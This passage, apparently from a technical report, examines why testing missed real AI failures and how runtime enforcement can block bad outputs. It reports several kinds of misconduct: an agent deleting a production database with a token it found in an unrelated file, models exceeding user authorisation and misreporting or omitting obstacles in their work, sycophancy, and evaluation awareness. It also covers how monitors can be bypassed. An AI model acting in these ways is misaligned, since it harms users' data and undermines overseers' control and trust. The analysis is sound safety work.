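The A/B test missed the sycophancy because it measured success by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, all of which flattery can improve. OpenAI had also added users' ratings as a training signal in this update, so the model was tested partly on the same kind of signal it had been trained on. Distribution shift probably doesn't explain the miss, since the test used live requests. OpenAI suspects that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened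 the main training signal that had limited sycophancy.

None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, had an entire section against sycophancy. But nobody had turned that section into a test that could block a release.

OpenAI also had a warning from some of its expert testers, who said that the model "felt" slightly off. The company weighed their concern against the good scores, released the update, and later called this the wrong decision. The warning may look stronger in hindsight than it did at the time. If testers say the same about most updates, including harmless ones, it is weak evidence of a problem. OpenAI doesn't report how often they do.

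OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and monitored early usage and user feedback over the weekend. By Sunday the problem was clear, and engineers changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Checking each reply would have required a judge with a definition of sycophancy, which OpenAI's release tests also lacked. With such a judge, OpenAI could have blocked the worst replies, such as those encouraging users to act on reckless impulses. Milder flattery is harder to block because a single compliment is usually acceptable, and the problem was how often the model gave them.

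Measuring that change would have required only a small test. Suppose a judge flags 5% of the old model's replies as sycophantic and 10% of the new model's. With 1,000 replies from each, a tester would have about a 99% chance of detecting the difference. The difficulty of detecting rare failures therefore had little to do with this case. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

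### Faults in the servers

Even a well-designed test can go out of date when the servers change. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the serving infrastructure that made some of Claude's replies worse in August and early September 2025.

One was a routing error. From 5 August, it sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for an upcoming feature that would let the model take in a million tokens at once. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

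Another fault, a misconfiguration from 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A reply to an English question might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

The third fault affected how the servers picked tokens. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the system sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. The software computed probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some operations to 32-bit, so different parts of the program could rank different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a bug in a routine called approximate top-k.

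Approximate top-k finds the most probable tokens quickly by accepting small errors among the less probable ones. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results. Unlike ordinary rounding differences, this bug could exclude a token that was far more probable than any other. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

The faults changed the elicitation probabilities, even for the same prompts. A bound that a vendor measures on one set of servers doesn't apply to servers that process the same prompt differently. The frequency of the routing error also varied between the services that sell Claude, affecting at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and less than 0.0004% on Google's.

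Anthropic had relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and releases to small groups of users. It says that its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The evaluations were also noisy. If a model normally gets 10% of a benchmark's questions wrong, but 20% of those sent to the wrong servers, then misrouting 0.8% of the questions raises the overall error rate to 10.08%. A test of 10,000 questions has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, so it could not detect that change. At the peak, when 16% were misrouted, the error rate would be 11.6%, which such a test would probably detect, but only if its questions went through the live routing system.

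Users noticed the faults first, and some complained in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their complaints from the normal variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August, after the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Privacy rules limited its engineers' access to the affected conversations, which made the faults harder to reproduce. A model's randomness also helps hide an intermittent fault, because a user who repeats a prompt and gets a better answer may attribute the bad one to chance.

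The failures also clustered by user, because once a request had gone to a wrong server, that user's follow-up requests were likely to go there as well. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted, and some had many. The share of affected requests therefore understates how bad the service was for some users.

A check on each request could have caught some of these failures. A short program can flag Thai characters in a reply to an English question, with exceptions for translation, and a parser can find syntax errors in code. Another program could have confirmed that each request went to the right type of server. But no simple rule identifies a reply that is just worse than it should have been. Anthropic has added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process and plans to run quality evaluations continuously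 on its production systems. Those evaluations would find a fault sooner but wouldn't stop the affected replies from reaching users.

### A wrong answer about refunds

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The airline's policy did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and later asked for the refund, but the airline refused.

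In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Civil Resolution Tribunal member Christopher Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. He also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the right policy on another page, saying that customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another.

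Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Whether or how the airline tested it is unknown. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, so the case doesn't establish that it was a language model. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) describes the refund policy as fabricated, which suggests that a model made it up, but a scripted chatbot with an outdated or badly worded answer could have produced the same text.

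A scripted chatbot would have given every customer the same wrong answer, and a single test question would have exposed it. A language model might have answered correctly in 99 runs out of 100, in which case Moffatt received a rare wrong answer. In February 2023, an airline employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the company had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. That fits a scripted answer slightly better, but it doesn't settle which kind of chatbot it was.

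The reply linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which ruled out applications after travel. In either case, a second model could have compared the reply with that page before the customer saw it, although it might have missed the contradiction. The airline could also have answered all refund questions with text that its staff had approved, which would have removed the need for judgement but made the replies less flexible.

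### A deleted database

An agent can act on a wrong output and cause damage before anyone reads it. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane describes how Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026. PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental firms.

The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. When a credential didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane's company had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also gave access to everything else in the account at Railway, the hosting company. The agent sent a single deletion request, and Railway carried it out in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

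When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it produced a text admitting that it had guessed and broken its rules. The text is weak evidence about the cause, because a model writes such an explanation after the event and in response to the question. The rule it quotes is narrower than most retellings suggest. It prohibits destructive git commands, which alter the history of a program's source code, unless the user asks for them, and it doesn't mention databases or storage volumes. Crane says the project also had its own explicit safety rules. All these rules were instructions to the model, and no code enforced them.

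Neither Cursor nor Anthropic could have tested every combination of a staging task, a faulty credential and an overly powerful token in a forgotten file, so the most likely cause is a kind of request that was never tested. The model may instead have sampled a rare output, since another run might have stopped and asked Crane what to do. Only repeated runs in a copy of the same environment could distinguish the two explanations, and neither Crane nor Railway reports trying any.

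Crane quotes Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as replying that this shouldn't be possible and that "We have evals for this." Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company continuously tests the assistant built into its product, which must submit destructive operations for a user's review. If Cooper meant those tests, they didn't cover Crane's agent, which called Railway's programming interface (API) directly.

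The danger in that interface was already documented. A customer had lost another volume around 13 April, eleven days earlier. In the Railway forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, an employee explained that API deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions on the company's dashboard.

A check at the API could have prevented the loss, either by requiring a confirmation that an agent can't supply or by refusing deletions from a token meant for managing web addresses. Railway chose a delay instead, announcing in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), dated 1 May, that volumes deleted through the API would remain recoverable for 48 hours, as on the dashboard. This gives the owner time to undo any deletion, whether an agent, a faulty script or a tired engineer requested it, without the API having to recognise the request as a mistake.

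The volume's deletion would have been harder to catch with a check inside the coding tool. The agent deleted it with an ordinary web request, which a filter that looks for familiar destructive commands might have let through.

### A model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model for long tasks with little human help, in October 2026. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the company abandoned the plan in late September because internal tests showed that the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and didn't always report accurately what it had done. Most of the public detail comes from remarks that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, made to the Wall Street Journal.

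Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, and adds that the Journal's report did not identify the evaluations. The model had improved at persisting with difficult tasks, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. A model that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle may also be more likely to do what the PocketOS agent did.

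This time the tests covered the relevant behaviour, and OpenAI acted on the results. After the GPT-4o episode, it had promised to treat problems such as deception as reasons to block a launch, and its decision on GPT-6.1 fits that promise. But OpenAI was also under heavy public scrutiny after its agents had broken into outside systems that summer, so the promise may not have been the main reason for the decision.

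Because GPT-6.1 never reached the public, nobody can compare the test results with its behaviour on live traffic. The press reports include neither failure rates nor the threshold for stopping a release. The case shows that a test can reveal a problem common enough to change a company's decision, but it provides no evidence about failures too rare to appear in those tests.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after it scrapped GPT-6.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the release, has a section on "Blocker Deception". According to its summary, which the commentator thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their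 work".

OpenAI therefore released a model with a known weakness in reporting, a few weeks after weak reporting was one reason for stopping another. The two decisions could be consistent, because the weakness may have been much smaller in GPT-6.2. The summary also says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, which makes its good test results harder to interpret.

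Checks on each request could reduce both problems OpenAI found in GPT-6.1. Code can limit which tools an agent may use, and it can compare a claim such as "I ran the tests" with the command log. Omissions are harder to catch because someone has to decide which obstacles the user needed to know about.

### How long the faults went unnoticed

The four failures that reached users lasted for very different lengths of time.

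| Failure | Start | Response | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's answer about refunds | 11 November 2022 or earlier | The airline admitted the error on 8 February 2023 | At least 89 days |
| Sycophancy in GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | OpenAI recognised the problem by 27 April | 3 days |
| Claude's routing error | 5 August 2025 | Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September | 30 days |
| PocketOS's deleted database | 24 April 2026 | Crane alerted Railway | Within 10 minutes |

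User feedback helped reveal the failure in every case. A missing database is obvious at once, and a sudden change in tone is obvious to millions of people. A plausible wrong answer or a slightly worse one can go unnoticed for weeks, even when it affects many people, so a company that waits for complaints will learn about such failures last.

### Failures without a denominator

None of these cases is clearly a rare sample, the failure one would most expect from a model that draws its outputs at random. Moffatt's chatbot and Crane's agent are possible examples, but nobody has shown how either would behave on a second attempt. Such failures may still be common, because one bad reply that doesn't recur seldom leads to an investigation, unlike a fault that affects thousands of people. A missing requirement can also go unnoticed for a long time because nobody counts the resulting failures. Calculator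 hacking in GPT-5.1 may have begun that way.

Case reports also can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Anthropic gave the share of requests that its routing error affected, but that isn't the share of replies that were bad. Nobody has published how many customers asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares, or how many times coding agents encountered a faulty credential and did something harmless. Pitis and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists over 1,000 cases. The rate would be 1 in 10,000 if those came from ten million uses, but 1 in ten million if they came from ten billion. The count can also rise while systems become safer, because more people use them or more journalists write about them.

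Public cases overrepresent failures that are dramatic, expensive or easy to explain, and underrepresent successful tests. A developer who finds and fixes a fault before release usually has nothing to announce. GPT-6.1 became news partly because OpenAI had planned to launch it within weeks. These four failures and one success therefore can't be used to estimate how often testing works.

Early reports can also be wrong about what happened. Crane wrote about 30 hours after the deletion, when PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup and the newer data seemed lost. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that the hosting company had wiped the backups too. Abdelwahab later wrote that Railway had recovered all the data, and that its separate disaster backups had only appeared to be unavailable. Railway had an interest in giving a reassuring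 account, and Crane wanted Railway's attention. One press report in the catalogue, AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), gives the date of the deletion as "Friday, April 25, 2026", but April 25 was a Saturday that year.

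## What theory says a check on every request can guarantee

Testing before release estimates how often a model will fail. A check on every request can stop a failing output before anyone uses it. This is called runtime enforcement, and the program or second model that carries it out is called the enforcer.

An enforcer must release nothing that breaks the requirement, and it must preserve the meaning of acceptable outputs. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker call these properties soundness and transparency in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a program can be sound by blocking every reply or transparent by releasing every reply. A transparent enforcer may still change the form of an acceptable output, for example by tidying the spacing in a JSON reply.

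### The guarantee

Suppose an enforcer meets four conditions:

- **Correctness:** the check has no bugs, and the model can't tamper with it.
- **Exactness:** the check passes an output only if the output meets the requirement itself, rather than something that usually goes along with it.
- **Coverage:** every output goes through the check before it has any effect.
- **Withholding:** if an output fails the check, or the check can't run, the output goes nowhere.

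The product then never releases an output that breaks the requirement, whatever the model's failure rate, because it releases only outputs that pass the check, and every output that passes meets the requirement.

The enforcer's guarantee is absolute, so the model's failure rate only affects how often users get no answer. With ten million requests and a failure rate of 0.1%, the enforcer blocks 10,000 outputs. If a bad update raises the failure rate to 50%, the enforcer blocks five million and still releases no failures. The vendor also doesn't have to assume any link between test prompts and live traffic, because the enforcer checks the live outputs.

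### What a single run can reveal

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) set out the basic theory of which rules a monitor can enforce if it observes only the steps a program has taken so far and can stop the program before its next step. The monitor must be able to check each run without comparing it with others. Once a run has broken the rule, no later step may repair it, because there is no guarantee that step will happen. Every violation must be detectable after a finite number of steps. Computer scientists call a rule that meets these conditions a safety property, meaning that a specified bad thing never happens.

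Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor allows every step until the program reads a file. From then on it allows everything except sending, and it stops the program if it tries to send a message. The same monitor would work for an agent that must not send email once it has opened a customer's records, however the model words the email. Several monitors can run at once and enforce all their rules, so a vendor can add a small check for each requirement.

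A checker can enforce requirements about the outside world only as far as it can observe that world. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) gives a simple proof. If two situations look identical to a checker but the output is acceptable in only one, the checker returns the same verdict in both and must be wrong in one.

Huang examined 456 recorded runs of a phone company's customer-service agent, which was not allowed to restore a line whose contract had ended. In 32 runs the agent saw a record of an ended contract, and in 30 of those it restored the line anyway. The benchmark scored 22 of the 30 as successes because it checked only the outcome. Huang then replayed the 30 requests through a gate, a program that can refuse a tool call, and it refused them all. The gate can stop the agent from restoring a line after a record has shown that its contract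 ended, but it can't guarantee that the agent never restores a line whose contract has ended, because the record may be missing or out of date.

Fairness across users usually involves many runs. A single refusal doesn't show whether a loan assistant treats applicants of different nationalities alike, because that depends on what it tells all of them. Ligatti and colleagues give a similar example, a requirement that a program's encryption keys be spread evenly over all possible values.

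An enforcer that keeps records across users can treat the whole service as one long run and enforce rules such as a daily limit on refunds. It still can't check what the model would have told the same applicant under a different name, because that run never happened. A vendor can get around this by enforcing a stricter rule, such as requiring every loan decision to match a published formula based on income and debt. Applicants with the same income and debt then get the same decision, but the enforcer also blocks reasonable decisions that depart from the formula.

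A monitor that can only block steps can't guarantee that a task gets completed, because blocking one step doesn't make another happen. Schneider describes a seller who has taken a customer's payment. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except delivering the service, but the seller can still do nothing. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) explains a related difficulty for monitors that only report. However long such a monitor watches, it can't reach a final verdict on "every request is eventually answered", because a late answer may still arrive and a later request may go unanswered. For systems that move at random among a finite number of states, Fischer replaces the final verdict with a provisional one that becomes more certain over time. A conversation fits this model poorly, because its text keeps growing and it rarely returns to an earlier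 state.

A monitor can detect when a program misses a 30-second deadline for answering, but it can't prevent this by stopping the program, because time keeps passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, therefore distinguishes actions that an enforcer can prevent from those it can only observe.

Ligatti and colleagues prove that an enforcer able to insert and suppress actions, not just stop a program, can enforce some requirements that aren't safety properties, including some that a task eventually be completed. For example, it might hold back a customer's payment until the agent has booked the ticket, then let both go through. A chatbot's enforcer could send a prepared apology after 30 seconds, so the customer would get a reply, but it wouldn't solve their problem.

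### How the conditions fail

Short checks are the easiest to get right, and engineers can generate a monitor automatically from a formal statement of the rule. The monitored program must also be unable to change the monitor. For example, an agent that can edit the file listing its permitted tools could remove the restriction.

A check can be inexact even when its code is perfect. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) describe an example from American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997. A monitor was supposed to detect faults in one of the aircraft's data connections by looking for implausible data, such as a roll rate above 40 degrees per second. When the aircraft stalled, it really did roll that fast. The monitor raised an alarm, the system reset the connection, and the pilots' main displays went blank while they were trying to recover.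 The monitor had followed its specification, but the specification relied on a poor indicator of the fault.

To achieve coverage, engineers must find every route by which an output can take effect. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some hidden deep inside it. Railway's recovery period, for example, did not cover the route that the PocketOS agent used. Huang adds that the gate must check the same state that the system later acts on. If an agent can edit a script after the enforcer approves it, the approval is worthless. A chatbot that displays each word as the model writes it also fails this condition if the enforcer checks only the finished reply.

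Withholding fails if the software releases outputs whenever the enforcer crashes or takes too long, or if nothing acts on the enforcer's verdict. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel levels and could generate a warning. Littlewood and Rushby recount that the aircraft's warning computer was designed to ignore that device unless both main fuel computers had failed. They think this was probably to avoid false alarms.

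### Exact detection and exact correction

Blocking leaves the user without an answer, so an enforcer that could replace a wrong answer with the right one would be more useful. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, prove that in one narrow setting this is possible exactly when perfect detection is possible. (This is a different Huang from the author of the telecom study.)

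In their setting, a language model translates a yes-or-no question into a logical formula. A conventional program called a solver decides whether any combination of true and false values satisfies the formula, and a checker verifies the result. The model then puts the answer into words, and may state the opposite of what the solver found.

According to the theorem, a monitor can catch every wrong conclusion without raising false alarms if and only if an enforcer can always deliver the right conclusion. To judge the model's conclusion, the monitor has to work out the right one from the solver's result, and an enforcer can then deliver it. Conversely, a monitor can detect every error by comparing the model's conclusion with the enforcer's.

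The proof assumes that the formula captures the user's question, that the solver's result is correct, and that a fixed rule turns this result into the answer. The first assumption is hard to meet. Huang and Deng cite a study in which a strong model perfectly translated only 38 of 150 statements into formal language.

The theorem relies on there being only two possible answers, so that rejecting one identifies the other. It doesn't extend to most of what a chatbot writes. For example, a program can tell that a reply isn't valid JSON without knowing what the reply should have contained, so it can block the reply but not correct it. Where the theorem does apply, the model's conclusion is unnecessary, and Huang and Deng recommend giving the user the solver's answer directly.

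### Checks that make mistakes

When a requirement needs judgement, the enforcer will have a miss rate and a false-block rate. Suppose a product receives ten million requests and doesn't retry after a block. If the model fails on 0.1% of requests, and the enforcer misses 5% of the failures and blocks 1% of the acceptable outputs, the results are as follows.

| | Released | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
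| Failing outputs | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Acceptable outputs | 9,890,100 | 99,900 | 9,990,000 |
| All outputs | 9,890,600 | 109,400 | 10,000,000 |

The enforcer cuts released failures from 10,000 to 500. It also blocks 99,900 good outputs, or about 10.5 for every failure it stops. It is therefore worth using only if releasing a failure does more than about 10.5 times as much harm as blocking a good output. That is probably true of dangerous medical advice but not of a slightly rude tone.

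With an imperfect enforcer, the model's failure rate matters again, because the enforcer releases a fixed share of the failures. If the vendor improves the model and it fails on only 0.01% of requests, the enforcer releases 50 failures instead of 500. It still blocks almost 100,000 good outputs, which is now about 105 for every failure it stops. A safer model can therefore make the enforcer harder to justify, unless the enforcer's false-block rate also falls.

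An enforcer's miss rate is estimated from a finite test. If the enforcer catches all of 300 known failures, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on its miss rate. If the model then produces 10,000 failures in production, the enforcer could still release up to about 100 of them.

That bound assumes 300 independent examples. If the 300 consist of 60 different failures, each worded five ways, and the enforcer treats all five versions alike, the bound rises to about 4.9%.

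The bound also applies only to failures like the 300 in the test, and representative failures are hard to collect. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a vendor would have to grade about 300,000 ordinary outputs to find 300. Having testers write the failures or generating them with an unrestricted model takes less work, but the results may differ from the live model's failures. If the same model selects the test failures and later serves as the enforcer, the failures it can't recognise never enter the test, so its measured miss rate will be close to zero however many it misses in use.

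The false-block rate is much easier to measure because acceptable outputs are plentiful. With 100,000 of them, a vendor can estimate a 1% rate to within about 0.06 percentage points.

### When a vendor can multiply error rates

The 500 released failures come from multiplying the model's failure rate by the enforcer's miss rate. This is valid whenever the miss rate refers to the failures the model produces on live traffic, because the chance that an output fails and gets through equals the chance that it fails times the chance that a failing output gets through.

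Combining two upper bounds means accounting for the chance that either is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby describe a rule for this, "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose 10,000 tests without a failure make a vendor 95% confident that the model's failure rate is below 0.03%, and the vendor is also 95% confident that the enforcer's miss rate is below 1%. The vendor can then be at least 90% confident that the product releases fewer than 3 failures per million requests, or fewer than 30 a day at ten million requests a day.

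Testing alone would need a million clean tests to support the same figure. Whether adding the enforcer reduces the amount of testing depends on where the 300 known failures came from. If the model fails on at most 0.03% of requests, finding 300 natural failures means grading about a million outputs or more. A vendor that has graded that many can run the enforcer on them and count the failures it would have released. If there are none, the rule of three gives the same bound of 3 per million directly, at 95% confidence.

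A vendor that adds a second enforcer can multiply the two miss rates only if their errors are independent. Suppose two classifiers each miss 5% of failures. If their errors were independent, only 0.25% of failures, or 25 of the 10,000, would get past both. But some failures are harder to recognise than others. Suppose each classifier misses 1% of the easy failures, which make up 90% of the total, and 41% of the hard ones. Each still misses 5% overall, but about 1.7%, or 169 of the 10,000, get past both, even if their errors are independent within each group. The separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment also failed together more often than independence would predict.

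Littlewood and Rushby show that the probabilities can be multiplied when the second component is simple enough that it may have no faults at all. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, and regulators expected it to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The other is hard-wired and far simpler, so Littlewood and Rushby ask how likely it is to contain any design fault, instead of how often it fails.

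Both systems can fail together only if the complex one fails and the simple one has a fault. The argument makes the worst-case assumption that a faulty simple system fails every time the complex one does. Whether the simple system has a fault is a fixed fact about its design. Knowing that fact doesn't change the chance that the complex system fails on a particular demand, so the two probabilities can be multiplied:

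P(both fail) ≤ P(complex system fails) × P(simple system has a fault)

Littlewood and Rushby extend this result to a simple monitor watching a complex system, as an enforcer watches a language model. Suppose the model breaks a format rule on 0.1% of requests, and the vendor believes there is a 1% chance that the format checker is faulty. The bound is then 1 in 100,000, or 100 released failures a day on ten million requests. This figure averages over the vendor's uncertainty about one program, which has a 99% chance of being perfect and releasing no failures, and a 1% chance of being faulty and releasing up to 10,000 a day.

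The argument also has to allow for causes that affect both components. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for the probability of such a cause:

P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P(complex system fails) × P(simple system has a fault)

They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C. If the other two probabilities are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the total is about 2 in 100,000, and shared causes account for half of it. For a chatbot, a shared cause could be an outdated refund policy that both the model and the enforcer consult. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) discuss a related problem, that an assessor's beliefs about the two components may not be independent. Someone who sees the complex system fail may start to doubt that the engineers understood the requirements for either component.

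This argument doesn't apply to a classifier whose developers already know that it misses some failures. Littlewood and Rushby hold that after a single failure in final testing, engineers can no longer claim that the component is possibly perfect and must replace all of it. A JSON validator could meet this standard, unlike a model that judges whether advice is harmful.

### What retries change

After a block, a product can have the model try again instead of giving the user nothing. Schneider considers a similar option, in which the monitor notifies a program that its step was not allowed so that the program can choose another. Retries don't weaken an exact enforcer, because it checks every attempt by the same standard. Their only effect is to reduce the number of unanswered requests, and they have no effect if the model is deterministic and receives the same prompt again.

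With an imperfect enforcer, the effect of retrying depends on how the failures are distributed. Suppose first that every attempt at every request fails independently with probability 0.1%. In the earlier example, allowing one retry then cuts unanswered requests from 109,400 to about 1,200 and adds only about 5 released failures.

Now suppose the model always fails on 0.1% of requests and never on the rest. The overall failure rate is the same, but each retry on one of those 10,000 requests produces another failing output that the enforcer might miss. If the enforcer misses each one with an independent probability of 5%, the share of these requests that end in a released failure within k attempts is 1 − 0.95ᵏ.

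| Attempts allowed | Released failures if every request is equally risky | Released failures if the model always fails on 0.1% of requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | 505 | 975 |
| 3 | 506 | 1,426 |
| 5 | 506 | 2,262 |
| 10 | 506 | 4,013 |

With unlimited attempts, all 10,000 requests in the last column would eventually end in a released failure. Results for real traffic probably lie between the two columns, since Larsen found that models refuse some harmful requests every time and comply with others in only some runs.

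A vendor can avoid most of this increase by allowing one retry and then either sending a fixed reply that staff have approved or passing the request to a person. The vendor should also measure the miss rate with retries switched on, because a test with one attempt per request would give 500 released failures in every row of the table. A limit on automatic retries doesn't stop users from rewording a blocked request and trying again, and each attempt is another chance to get an output that the enforcer misses.

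## Enforcing requirements with program code

A program can enforce a requirement while the model is writing, after it has finished, or just before a tool acts on the output. At each point, the guarantee is absolute only if the program meets the conditions for sound enforcement. Most importantly, the program must check the requirement itself, and no output can be able to bypass the check. Suppose a shop's support agent issues refunds by filling in a single field, and the amount must be a whole number of dollars from 0 to 100.

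### Constrained decoding

In constrained decoding, software works out at every step which tokens can still lead to a valid output and masks the others, meaning it sets their probability to zero. The decoder then picks from the remaining tokens as usual.

The agent's output has to look like `{"refund": 40}`. The software can supply the fixed text, so the model chooses only the digits and when to stop. If every token is a single digit or the closing brace, these rules are enough:

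| Number so far | Tokens the model may choose next |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Any digit |
| 0 | Closing brace |
| 1 to 9 | Any digit, or closing brace |
| 10 | 0, or closing brace |
| 11 to 100 | Closing brace |

The model can't write 150, because after 15 it can only close the brace. It can't write −5, 07 or "ninety" either. Real vocabularies also contain tokens with several digits, so the software has to check whole tokens against the rules instead of single characters.

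Once the closing brace appears, the output matches the schema (the formal description of the format), whatever the prompt or the random draw. This guarantee is absolute but covers only the format. If a customer paid 90 dollars for two items and returned the one that cost 40, a refund of 90 dollars would match the schema but be 50 dollars too high.

Masking can also change which valid answer the model gives. Suppose that, without a mask, the model would write 150 in 90% of runs, 90 in 8% and 15 in 2%. The mask allows both 1 and 9 as the first digit, so the model still starts with 1 in 92% of runs and with 9 in 8%. After 15, the model would usually add a 0, but the mask permits only the closing brace. The model therefore writes 15 in 92% of runs and 90 in 8%, although without the mask it would write 90 four times as often as 15.

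| Refund | No mask | Retrying until the answer is valid | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 90 | 8% | 80% | 8% |
| 15 | 2% | 20% | 92% |

*Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (Sun and Meel, 2026) describes how a decoder could avoid this distortion. It would weight each token by the chance that the finished output satisfies the rule:

P(token | rule) ∝ P(token) × P(finished output satisfies the rule | text so far and token)

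In the example, only 2 in 92 numbers that start with 1 are valid, so the 1 gets a weight of 0.92 × 2/92, or 0.02. The 9 gets 0.08 × 1, or 0.08. The number would then start with 9 in 80% of runs, as it does with retries. A mask replaces the second factor, the valid share, with 1 whenever it is above zero.

Calculating that factor exactly requires adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations. For a broad class of rules, nobody knows a fast exact way even to count them. Sun and Meel therefore train a simpler statistical model to imitate the language model and estimate the factor from that. They prove a bound on the estimation error, but it doesn't cover differences between the simpler model and the language model.

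In the refund example, a model that usually writes 150 has probably misread the order. A range check on the unmasked output would reveal this, but the mask hides it by turning the 150 into a valid refund of 15. A vendor can reduce this risk by permitting an answer such as "refer to staff", or by letting the model write any integer and checking the range afterwards.

The guarantee also doesn't cover unfinished outputs. Masking ensures that the text so far can still be completed validly, but the model may reach its length limit first. If the limit cuts off `{"refund": 100}` before the last zero, the output is `{"refund": 10`. A strict parser rejects this, but a lenient program that adds missing braces would pay the customer 10 dollars instead of 100.

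The software therefore has to treat every unfinished output as a failure. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) follow this rule in *Recall Isn't Enough* when they score systems that produce structured decisions. One model they tried, Hy3-preview, produced no readable decision when limited to 2,200 tokens. Leaving out such runs would have made the model look as if it had never failed.

### Checks, repairs and retries

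A check on the finished output can use information that isn't in the schema. For a refund, the program parses the output, checks the type and range of the amount, and looks up the order. If the customer paid 60 dollars, the program rejects a refund of 90 dollars. No refund can then exceed the recorded payment, though the record may be wrong.

When an output fails, the program can sometimes repair it. Removing stray formatting marks around the JSON leaves the refund amount unchanged. Replacing 150 with 100 is riskier, because the order may not support a refund of 100.

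The program can also ask the model again, which takes time. If each attempt is independently valid with the same probability v, the average number of attempts is 1/v. *ATLAS-RTC* (Cruz, 2026) tested whether controlling the model while it writes reduces the need for retries. The test ran 120 trials on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, with no retries. With ambiguous prompts, the share of outputs that matched the required JSON format rose from 56.7% to 76.7%. At those rates, the average number of attempts would fall from 1.76 to 1.30.

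In calls to three simulated tools, the success rate rose from 28.3% to 58.3%. For one of them, a search tool, it rose from 0% to 90%. If each tool had the same number of trials, the search tool accounts for the whole gain.

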